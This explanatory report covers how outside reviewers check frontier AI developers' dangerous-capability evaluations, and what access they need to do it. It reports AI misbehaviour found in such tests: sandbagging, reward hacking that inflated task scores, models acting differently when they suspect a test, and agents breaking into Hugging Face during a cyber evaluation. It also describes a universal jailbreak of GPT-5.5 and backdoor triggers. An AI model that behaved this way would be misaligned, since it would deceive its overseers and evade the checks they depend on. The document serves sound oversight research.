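# Access for External Reviewers of Dangerous-Capability Evaluations at Frontier AI Developers

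## What external reviewers check, and why access limits their conclusions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. AI developers run these tests themselves and use the results to help decide which safeguards a model gets. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the tests usually cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it.

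A company that tests its own product has reasons to find it safe, and much of the evidence is confidential. So developers, and more recently governments, bring in external reviewers from outside the company to test the model or examine the company's tests. How much these reviewers can conclude depends on what they saw. A reviewer who used a chat window for a week and one who read the raw test logs may both report finding no dangerous capability, but the strength of their evidence differs greatly.

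### From a named risk to a release decision

An evaluation starts with the developer naming a harm and working out, usually with experts in the field, how it would come about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this threat modelling. For biological weapons, the experts might decide that an amateur can find the facts in a library and that the main obstacle is laboratory work, such as identifying why a culture died and correcting the protocol.

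The developer then sets a threshold, a level of ability at which it has committed to act differently. Thresholds tend to be phrases, such as "substantially assisting" with weapons development, that somebody has to turn into a score.

Next, staff build tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. They ask the model questions about wet-lab protocols instead of asking it to make a pathogen, or test it on a simulated computer network. These tasks can be poor substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge that may measure little more than general knowledge of microbiology.

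The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most the model can do. Testers often use a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. They also choose a harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry. These choices greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute on a simulated network, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget.

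Scoring requires human judgment. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scorer in some of its successes, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those.

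Finally, the developer decides how to proceed. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release or further training. If the model stays below the threshold, those extra duties do not apply, so a wrongly low score is the most worrying error.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Success shows that a model can complete a dangerous task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different setup, other tools or more attempts. A model's capability on a task is the best score it could reach under any setup within an adversary's means. Evaluators try only some of those setups, so the measured score is at most equal to the true capability, provided somebody has removed successes that came from cheating or from answers the model had already met in training. OpenAI accepts that testers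 should report a result as a lower bound when performance is still improving as they push harder.

A false negative is a test or review that finds no dangerous capability where one exists. Too little time can cause one even if the review has no other fault. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A reviewer with time for 50 attempts has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no successes. With 150 attempts, the chance drops to about 5%. A 2% success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can also keep trying, and the danger depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

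Running more attempts doesn't eliminate every false negative. If the reviewer has only the public version of a model, with its refusals in place, even a thousand attempts may measure only those refusals and not the model's capabilities. A model may also recognise the test and underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and its scores will then look like those of a weak model.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting the model understand that high scores might block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found none in the comparison samples. OpenAI presents the model's behaviour as reassuring but its suspicion as a reason for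 caution, which seems fair. A reviewer who saw only the answers could not have known about that suspicion.

### Testing the model and checking the developer's tests

External reviewers do two different jobs. One is to test the model with their own tasks and methods and report what it did. The other is to check the developer's tests by finding out how the company got its results and whether they support its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first job "robustness" assessment and the second "confirmation". Confirmation can mean re-running the company's tests, examining their design, or following the argument from the results to the release decision.

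A reviewer can test a model very well and still miss a fault in the developer's own testing. For example, a developer might set its danger threshold at 60 correct answers out of 100 on laboratory protocols. Its new model gets 50 right, but a bug in the scoring program rejects three in ten correct answers, so the recorded score is 35. An external reviewer tests the same model with her own well-made questions and a strong harness, and also finds that it is below the danger level. Her conclusion is correct and agrees with the developer's, so nobody notices the bug. A year later, the next model gets 80 answers right, the program records 56, and the developer releases the model as below the threshold.

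More access to the model would not have helped her. She needed the scoring code and a few dozen of the marked answers.

A reviewer who had read only the written description of the scoring would have found nothing wrong with it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing methodology cannot catch implementation errors, and that documents describe a system as its designers intended it. Checking a developer's work therefore requires records of what happened during the tests, which companies are less used to sharing than documents or logins.

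Sometimes outsiders can practically only check a developer's tests, not run their own. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain it to reach the biological or cyber capability that the company's rules class as "High". Finding out meant training the model to be dangerous, which required equipment and skills that few organisations outside the large developers have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company instead spent several weeks sharing test outputs and training details with outside assessors, changed its procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. The shortage of equipment elsewhere is a good reason for this arrangement,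 but it also means that the assessors were judging experiments that OpenAI had chosen and run.

METR lists its evaluations of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement. Because the models' weights are public, METR could test their capabilities without permission. But it could not have used the weights to check the companies' own safety tests, because those records stay inside the company unless it shares them voluntarily or is legally required to.

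Outside specialists also write tests for developers to run in-house. This gives a developer a good test, but it is not an external review, because nobody outside the developer has looked at how it used the test.

### The main reviewers and their funding

Five organisations come up again and again.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. By its own account METR lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them and has a small contract with the European AI Office.
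- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission, in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) reports investment from venture funds and some continuing philanthropic support, and in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) the organisation says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value.
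- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, grants from the developers' own Forum, and income from licensing evaluations to developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and, by the AI Security Institute's own figures, £66 million of funding a year. It is also one of METR's funders.
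- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Department of Commerce and runs on federal money. It evaluates models and works on standards for doing so.

Developers can fund external reviewers indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* records that SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology, with support from the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the fund's backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. OpenAI names the test among the independent evaluations that supplemented its own work on GPT-5. This funding does not make it a bad test, but "independent" can describe a reviewer's methods without indicating who funded the work.

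### From red-teaming to the pledges of 2026

In 2022 and early 2023, outside testing mostly meant red-teaming. A developer invited specialists to provoke an unreleased model into misbehaving, and they reported what they found, with no agreed method and no threshold to compare it against. The oldest evaluation on METR's *Featured Research* list, from March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude. The UK AI Security Institute started building its evaluation team in November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In 2024, OpenAI included results from METR and Apollo in the system card for o1, the public document that accompanied the model. Nearly all of this work tested models. The first reviews of a developer's own evidence on METR's list date from October 2025 and cover the gpt-oss experiments and an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

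Access then widened quickly. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in more established industries. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier external evaluations had involved. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught such an incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from deeper access for evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the developers.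 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI promised something similar and that six companies signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation. By mid-October, six METR employees had access at Anthropic close to that of its own risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These arrangements are all voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

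### Three ways of getting the evidence

In a curated briefing, the developer selects and presents the evidence. The audience is typically an advisory body, which gives opinions on what the developer shows it but cannot impose a decision or require the developer to provide evidence.

Under deep access by consent, reviewers look for evidence themselves, within limits the company has agreed to, and the company could later withdraw that access. The fullest version so far is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

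Under access by law, a statute gives a review body the right to obtain evidence and penalises a company that withholds it.

The scoring bug shows how these forms of access differ. In a briefing, the advisory body sees a score of 35 against a threshold of 60. The developer leaves out the scoring code because it doesn't know the code is faulty. An embedded evaluator can open the code out of curiosity, if the agreement covers it. A statutory body can demand the code over the developer's objection, but its staff must first think to ask for it.

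The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", while *Frontier AI Auditing* bases its definition of an audit on deep, secure access to non-public information. The Forum's rule protects real secrets, but it requires someone to decide what information is necessary before anyone knows where the fault lies.

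## Working out what a reviewer must see to test a safety claim

A reviewer can accept whatever access the developer offers and then see what conclusions it supports. Starting from the safety claim and working back to the access is safer, because she then knows before signing an agreement which conclusions will be out of reach. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the claim out in full, saying who might do the harm, with which version of the model, and compared with what.
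2. List everything that has to be true for the developer's evidence to support the claim.
3. For each item, suppose that it is false and work out which test or record would then look different.
4. Ask for the least access that allows the reviewer to run that test or read that record.
5. Write anything she could not check into the conclusion as an assumption.

The main way to work out what a reviewer must see is to suppose that each item the safety claim depends on is false, and ask which records would then look different. A record that would look the same whether or not something had gone wrong can't help the reviewer test the claim.

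### What the claim means

The claim "this model does not give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon" can mean several things. A novice could be a recent biology graduate or someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Help is "meaningful" only relative to a baseline, such as a search engine or last year's models. "This model" could mean the trained model on its own or the finished product, with filters that block dangerous questions.

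OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 recommends different test setups for claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models. To test capability, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could manage. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.

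By the novice claim, the developer might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the filters would stop a novice from getting it, or that the model adds little to what a novice can already find. The reviewer can mostly ignore the filters if the developer says the model lacks the knowledge, but nearly everything depends on them if the developer concedes that the model has it. The reviewer should get the developer to commit in writing to one of these meanings before asking for anything else.

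### The links in the argument

The table breaks the claim into six links. It assumes that the developer relies on both low test scores and safeguards.

| Link | Evidence that would test it | Least access that yields it | Error left undetected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tested is the one in use | Version identifiers, current filters and tools, and a list of changes since the tests | Query access to the tested and released versions, plus deployment records | A later version, or a new search tool, gives more help than the tested model did |
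| Elicitation was strong enough | Scores as budget and attempts increase; full transcripts with the model's reasoning | A helpful-only model, with the reviewer's own tools and enough computing budget | Refusals, a weak setup or deliberate underperformance look like inability |
| The tasks measure the real risk | The threat model, the questions and the marking guide, read by experienced laboratory biologists | Confidential reading access; no access to the model | The test measures textbook knowledge and misses the practical steps where novices fail |
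| The developer reported all results | A complete index of test runs, including abandoned ones | Read-only access to the index, and raw logs that the reviewer picks herself | The developer left out the runs or versions that scored highest |
| The inference from results to threshold is sound | The threshold and the date it was set; the full argument, with its margins of error | The unredacted risk assessment, and interviews with the people who made the decision | Staff moved the threshold after seeing the scores, or took a lack of evidence for proof of safety |
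| The safeguards hold | Results of determined attacks on the product; evidence on how well the company protects the weights | Permission to attack the product as released, and security records | A known trick unlocks the help, or a thief runs the model without its filters |

A reviewer can't be more confident in the whole argument than in its weakest link. If she is 95% sure of each of the six links and the possible errors are independent, she should be only about 74% sure (0.95⁶) that all six hold. If one link fails, the developer hasn't shown that the claim is true, though it could still be true.

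A reviewer needs to check that the tested model matches the one in use, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes several ways the two can differ. A company can change the filters, the tools or the standing instructions while the model itself stays the same. It may also run many versions at once, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a true finding about the flagship product can still be misleading. The paper suggests using statistical signatures of a model's outputs to check that the audited and deployed models match, but says researchers don't yet understand the limits of such techniques well and have hardly studied whether they would reveal a changed filter or instruction. For now, the reviewer therefore needs the deployment records too.

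Reviewers need expertise more than access to judge the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum warns of tests so easy that they can't distinguish current models from dangerous ones, tests so hard that they miss risks already within reach, and tests that assume a single level of user skill. The last fault is serious when the safety claim is about novices. A model that gives correct but terse answers may be useless to a beginner even if it helps an expert, while one that explains a basic technique clearly may help a beginner but score zero on an expert-level test.

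Published reports do little to help a reviewer find missing results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, was written because developers cite such tests to support important safety claims but vary widely in how much detail they give. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, and notes that several companies already share many details with selected outside bodies. Such a standard makes the reported tests easier to judge, but a developer could follow it for five tests and never mention a sixth. To find the sixth, the reviewer needs an index that the testing software generates automatically, and she must choose for herself which entries to open.

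Outsiders have already checked the step from evidence to conclusion in another area of risk. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, with an appendix on how the two differed, so readers can see where its opinion changed. A reviewer of the novice claim can look for, among other things, what the Frontier Model Forum calls overconfidence in adversary limitations. For example, "a novice would fail in the laboratory anyway" may be true, but it is a separate factual claim and needs its own evidence.

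### Valid tests of a model that uses tools

Many older evaluations scored a model's answers to questions. Today a novice can use an agent with tools, so the reviewer has to test the model together with its harness.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information as a long session fills up. A harness without it would have understated the model's ability. This evidence comes from cyber tests, but a laboratory project that runs for weeks seems just as likely to depend on how well the model retains information. Outside reviewers may not know which features a new model needs, so they should also have access to the developer's advice on elicitation. OpenAI says it gives evaluators such advice, and it asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding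 agent. That is a sensible minimum, though a coding tool may not be the best one for laboratory questions.

OpenAI notes that extra computing matters most where success is easy to verify, as in many cyber tasks. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't. A novice with ten conflicting laboratory protocols may not know which is right, so a model that is correct one time in ten is probably less useful to her than to the hacker. But she could ask the model to compare the protocols, or try several. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A reviewer could adapt this to biology by including the cost of failed experiments.

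OpenAI lists five hazards that can invalidate a score. Reward hacking (exploiting a shortcut) and contamination (having seen the answers, or being able to look them up) usually raise it. Refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging usually lower it, so they matter most for a safety claim. A reviewer can't detect any of these from a table of scores, but can find refusals in the answers, broken tasks in the task files and error logs, and signs of sandbagging in the reasoning traces. OpenAI says evaluators should examine samples for these problems in every assessment.

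Safeguard tests need a realistic attacker. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method of getting past its safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout a conversation. OpenAI concludes that testers should match the attack to the adversary, since a weak attack can miss a real danger and an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate one. Even for the novice claim, the reviewer should assume the attacker has at least some expert help, because a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert has published.

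### Four levels of assurance

The link-by-link method gives a reviewer a list of requests, but readers of her report also need a short way to tell how much she checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. In the table, black-box access means inputs and outputs only, grey-box access adds some internals or versions with fewer safeguards, and white-box access includes the weights and internal workings.

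| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors still take on trust | Kind of conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text and removable filters; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | "We found no evidence of this capability in three weeks of testing" |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; sample logs; records of computing use; safety documents; interviews across the company | That the areas they did not sample resemble those they did, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules" |
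| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | "The company kept to the restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat" |

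The levels differ most in how much their results depend on the company's honesty. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, although the paper says a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The paper's cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels.

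AAL-1 does not give auditors enough access to check elicitation for the novice claim. They can switch off the filters around the model, but the paper does not expressly list access to a helpful-only model, so the model may still refuse requests as it was trained to. AAL-2 lets auditors remove every safeguard and covers most of the access in the six-link table. It is not enough to fully check the reporting of results, because auditors see only samples of the logs and could miss a run that the company deliberately hid.

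Even AAL-4 does not guarantee that the tests are valid. Tamper-evident logs can prove that a company ran its quiz on laboratory work as it said, but the quiz may still fail to predict what a novice could do in a laboratory. The paper covers the need for valid tests under a separate heading, so a reader who sees only the level could easily overlook it. A single level can also hide large differences in access. A reviewer who has excellent access to the model but almost none to the company's decisions should report the two separately.

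### Whether anyone has reached the upper levels

No reviewer can have completed an AAL-3 engagement yet, because the level requires several years of work and in January 2026 the paper placed the best existing reviews, including METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, at AAL-1. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, also runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described its pilot audits as planned.

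METR's pilot with four developers in February and March 2026 went beyond AAL-1 in some respects. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But the assessment window lasted one month, and the pilot assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies, not from biological weapons.

METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, announced in October 2026, comes closest to AAL-3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff can share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The article also reports that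 Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This arrangement falls short of AAL-3 because auditors at that level would have the authority to examine any system or decision without needing the company's approval.

The missing architecture details probably matter little for testing the novice claim. The exclusion of customer data could matter more if it covers conversations that would show whether real users have got past the safeguards. Reviewers' access also doesn't match their expertise. SecureBio, the biosecurity specialist, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and does narrower reviews, according to Infobae. METR, whose main subject is loss of control, has had the deepest access.

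Current methods also limit the upper levels. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and AAL-4 is infeasible, but they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if large investments begin soon. The main difficulty is proving that the company has left nothing important out. Someone can switch off a safeguard in a moment, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Proposed remedies include rewards for whistleblowers and records that account for all of a company's computing. Cryptographic proofs could confirm facts about a model without revealing it, but they are currently too slow to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but so far only with small models not in commercial use.

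Even with better records, reviewers would still face the question of what tests can prove. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model which hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They say behavioural tests cannot verify limits on catastrophic capability, but accept that such tests are often adequate for narrow, less consequential limits. The novice claim is hard to place because its wording is narrow but its consequences are catastrophic. Their argument is strongest where the model might be sandbagging. Better tools and more attempts do help with ordinary under-elicitation.

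Access to a model's internals could help reviewers detect sandbagging. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At that rate, 10,000 honest answers would produce about 100 false alarms, which a review team could read. But good results on known examples of deception do not show that the probes would catch an unfamiliar kind, and Seth and Sankarapu think these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

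Widening a review also makes its results harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, says that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance. The upper levels, which require auditors to look at whole companies, would catch faults that a test of one model misses, but probably no one can yet combine those findings into a single reliable estimate of risk.

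### Where a developer and an auditor would differ

A developer and an independent auditor could agree on all six links and still want different access. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" to outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that nobody can set an upper bound on a system's risks without testing versions that lack the safeguards. If the developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, the paper is right, because refusals could hide that capability.

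They would also choose different results to re-run. The Forum says that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves money, and the Forum reasonably points out that full replication takes a lot of time and computing and may expose company secrets. But a faulty scoring program can produce a low score that looks neither surprising nor close to a threshold, so an auditor would also want to re-run some randomly chosen results.

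The Forum suggests that limited checks may be enough for models far below a danger threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier system and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The Forum's approach uses fewer resources but is partly circular, because it relies on the developer's own tests to determine how far below the threshold a model is, and those are the tests the reviewer is meant to check.

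*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of what auditors demand at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive known in the literature. It contrasts this with a voluntary standard for evaluators that sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. Under that standard, a reviewer could test the model thoroughly and read about the developer's methods, but would have no right to open the scoring code or ask the people who set the threshold when they set it.

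When a company refuses access without an adequate reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. A developer could reasonably reply that some secrets are too valuable to share and that refusing is not an admission of guilt. Whatever the reason for refusing, the part of the safety claim that depends on the withheld material remains untested. If the company will not provide the index of test runs, for example, the reviewer can say that the results she saw support the novice claim, but that she does not know whether she saw all the results.

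## Setting access to the model, to information and to time

Once a reviewer knows which parts of a safety claim she has to test, she must tell the developer what access she needs. A phrase like "deep access" is too vague to put in an agreement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers more exact terms. It separates what the reviewer can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has, then combines these into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3.

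The AL names resemble the AAL-1 to AAL-4 of *Frontier AI Auditing*, but an AL lists what a reviewer gets when she tests a model, while an AAL describes how much assurance an audit gives. A reviewer can have AL3 access and still use it badly.

### What each level contains

In the levels, "chain of thought" is another name for a model's reasoning traces. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to write each possible next token, and logits are the raw scores used to calculate them. Activations are the numbers that pass through the model's internal layers as it runs. Gradients show how the model's output would shift if its inputs, activations or weights changed slightly. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.

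| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints (versions saved during training); a helpful-only model; the chain of thought; a switch for the input and output filters | Fine-tuning (further training) on any data the reviewer chooses; control over how the model picks its next token; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal that the reviewer defines; full access to the filters |
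| Training data | Topics and sources left out; dangerous dual-use topics left in; the document setting out intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the datasets, and how the company selected and screened them |
| Deployment | The system prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools, data access and sampling | The design of the agent's harness, including how it filters outside sources |
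| The developer's own tests | Assertions about the test runs, including any conflicting results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | A list of them; the design of filters and refusal rules; performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including attack prompts; rules on staff access |
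| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what counts as appropriate. "Best practice" means what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risk, "the state of the art" means the forefront of research and governance, and "more innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art.

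Charnock and colleagues base AL1 partly on inference. Under the Code, signatories give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should have the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are probably similar. AL2 consists of kinds of access that companies have provided at some point. For example, OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the British and American government institutes details of their filters.

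The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result or where secure tools make white-box access practical. It describes AL2 as clearly within companies' reach today. But it says that the Code is open to interpretation, that private arrangements may differ from the public record, and that best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply. A reviewer also can't use a standard based on what companies already do to judge whether her access is enough for the conclusion she wants to draw.

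The labels are slightly inconsistent. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", but most of the safeguard details it includes belong to the tier that the paper elsewhere calls "substantial". The paper describes AL1 reviewers as short of time, yet gives them the same 20 days as AL2 reviewers. It classes access to some activations as grey-box, but grants none before AL3. It also counts a helpful-only model as black-box because the reviewer still sees only inputs and outputs, while others use grey-box for any version with fewer safeguards. An agreement should therefore list each item of access, not just the level, such as "AL2".

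### What each kind of model access can reveal

Suppose a reviewer asks a model 100 times to work out why a virus culture died and gets no useful answers. The conclusions she can draw from this result depend on her access to the model, to information and to time.

When a reviewer has only the public interface, filters and refusals may hide what the model can do, and rate limits may leave her with too few answers for reliable statistics. If the model is already on sale, she is too late to affect its release. She can catch almost no false negatives except glaring ones, where the finished product gives dangerous help that the developer's tests missed.

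With the filters off, a reviewer can find cases where the model had a useful answer and a filter blocked it. A model with safety training may also give a vague answer instead of refusing outright, and a marker would record that as ignorance. A reviewer can catch this error by testing a helpful-only model, which lacks the trained refusals. Checkpoints can also help. If a version from the middle of training solves a problem that the final one doesn't, safety training may have hidden the ability without removing it.

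The chain of thought shows how the model arrived at its answer. The reviewer may find that the model identified why the culture died but deliberately left the cause out of its answer, or that a broken tool stopped it halfway. She still has to rely on the chain of thought to reflect the model's real reasons.

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability no prompt has reached, including one the model is withholding. The reviewer could train the model on 50 worked examples and test it on 100 new problems. If its score rises from 0 to 60, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, because 50 examples are unlikely to teach that much biology. She would need a control, such as a weaker model trained on the same examples, to check that the examples didn't give away the answers.

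Activations and gradients help a reviewer find failures that she would almost never find by asking the model questions. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. Gradients show which changes to the input make the behaviour more likely, which gives the reviewer a direction to search in. She can also alter the activations directly, or train probes to read them. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks uncovered dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs had missed.

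A reviewer with a copy of the weights could do all this on her own machines, out of the company's sight, but she will rarely need a copy, and AL3 doesn't list one. The company can instead offer white-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers, or let her work on its premises. Both options reduce the security risk.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued for going beyond queries before these levels were proposed. Charnock and colleagues take the categories of black-box, grey-box and white-box access from that paper, and cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Practice has changed since 2024, mainly because some evaluators now see the chain of thought, but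 Charnock and colleagues still described access in 2026 as inconsistent and limited to days rather than weeks.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, gives it as the main reason for white-box access.

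The reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark has included speculation that the model might be in a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to check whether such speculation affects behavior. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. A reviewer with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they can at best read a model's reasoning, not edit it.

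Reading a model's reasoning also misses much of its evaluation awareness. Anthropic found unspoken signs of this awareness in the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned it. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and always affects black-box results.

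Apollo therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations as a minimum. It also asks for any steering tools the company uses, which change a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo proposes, as a general rule, that external evaluators get whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well.

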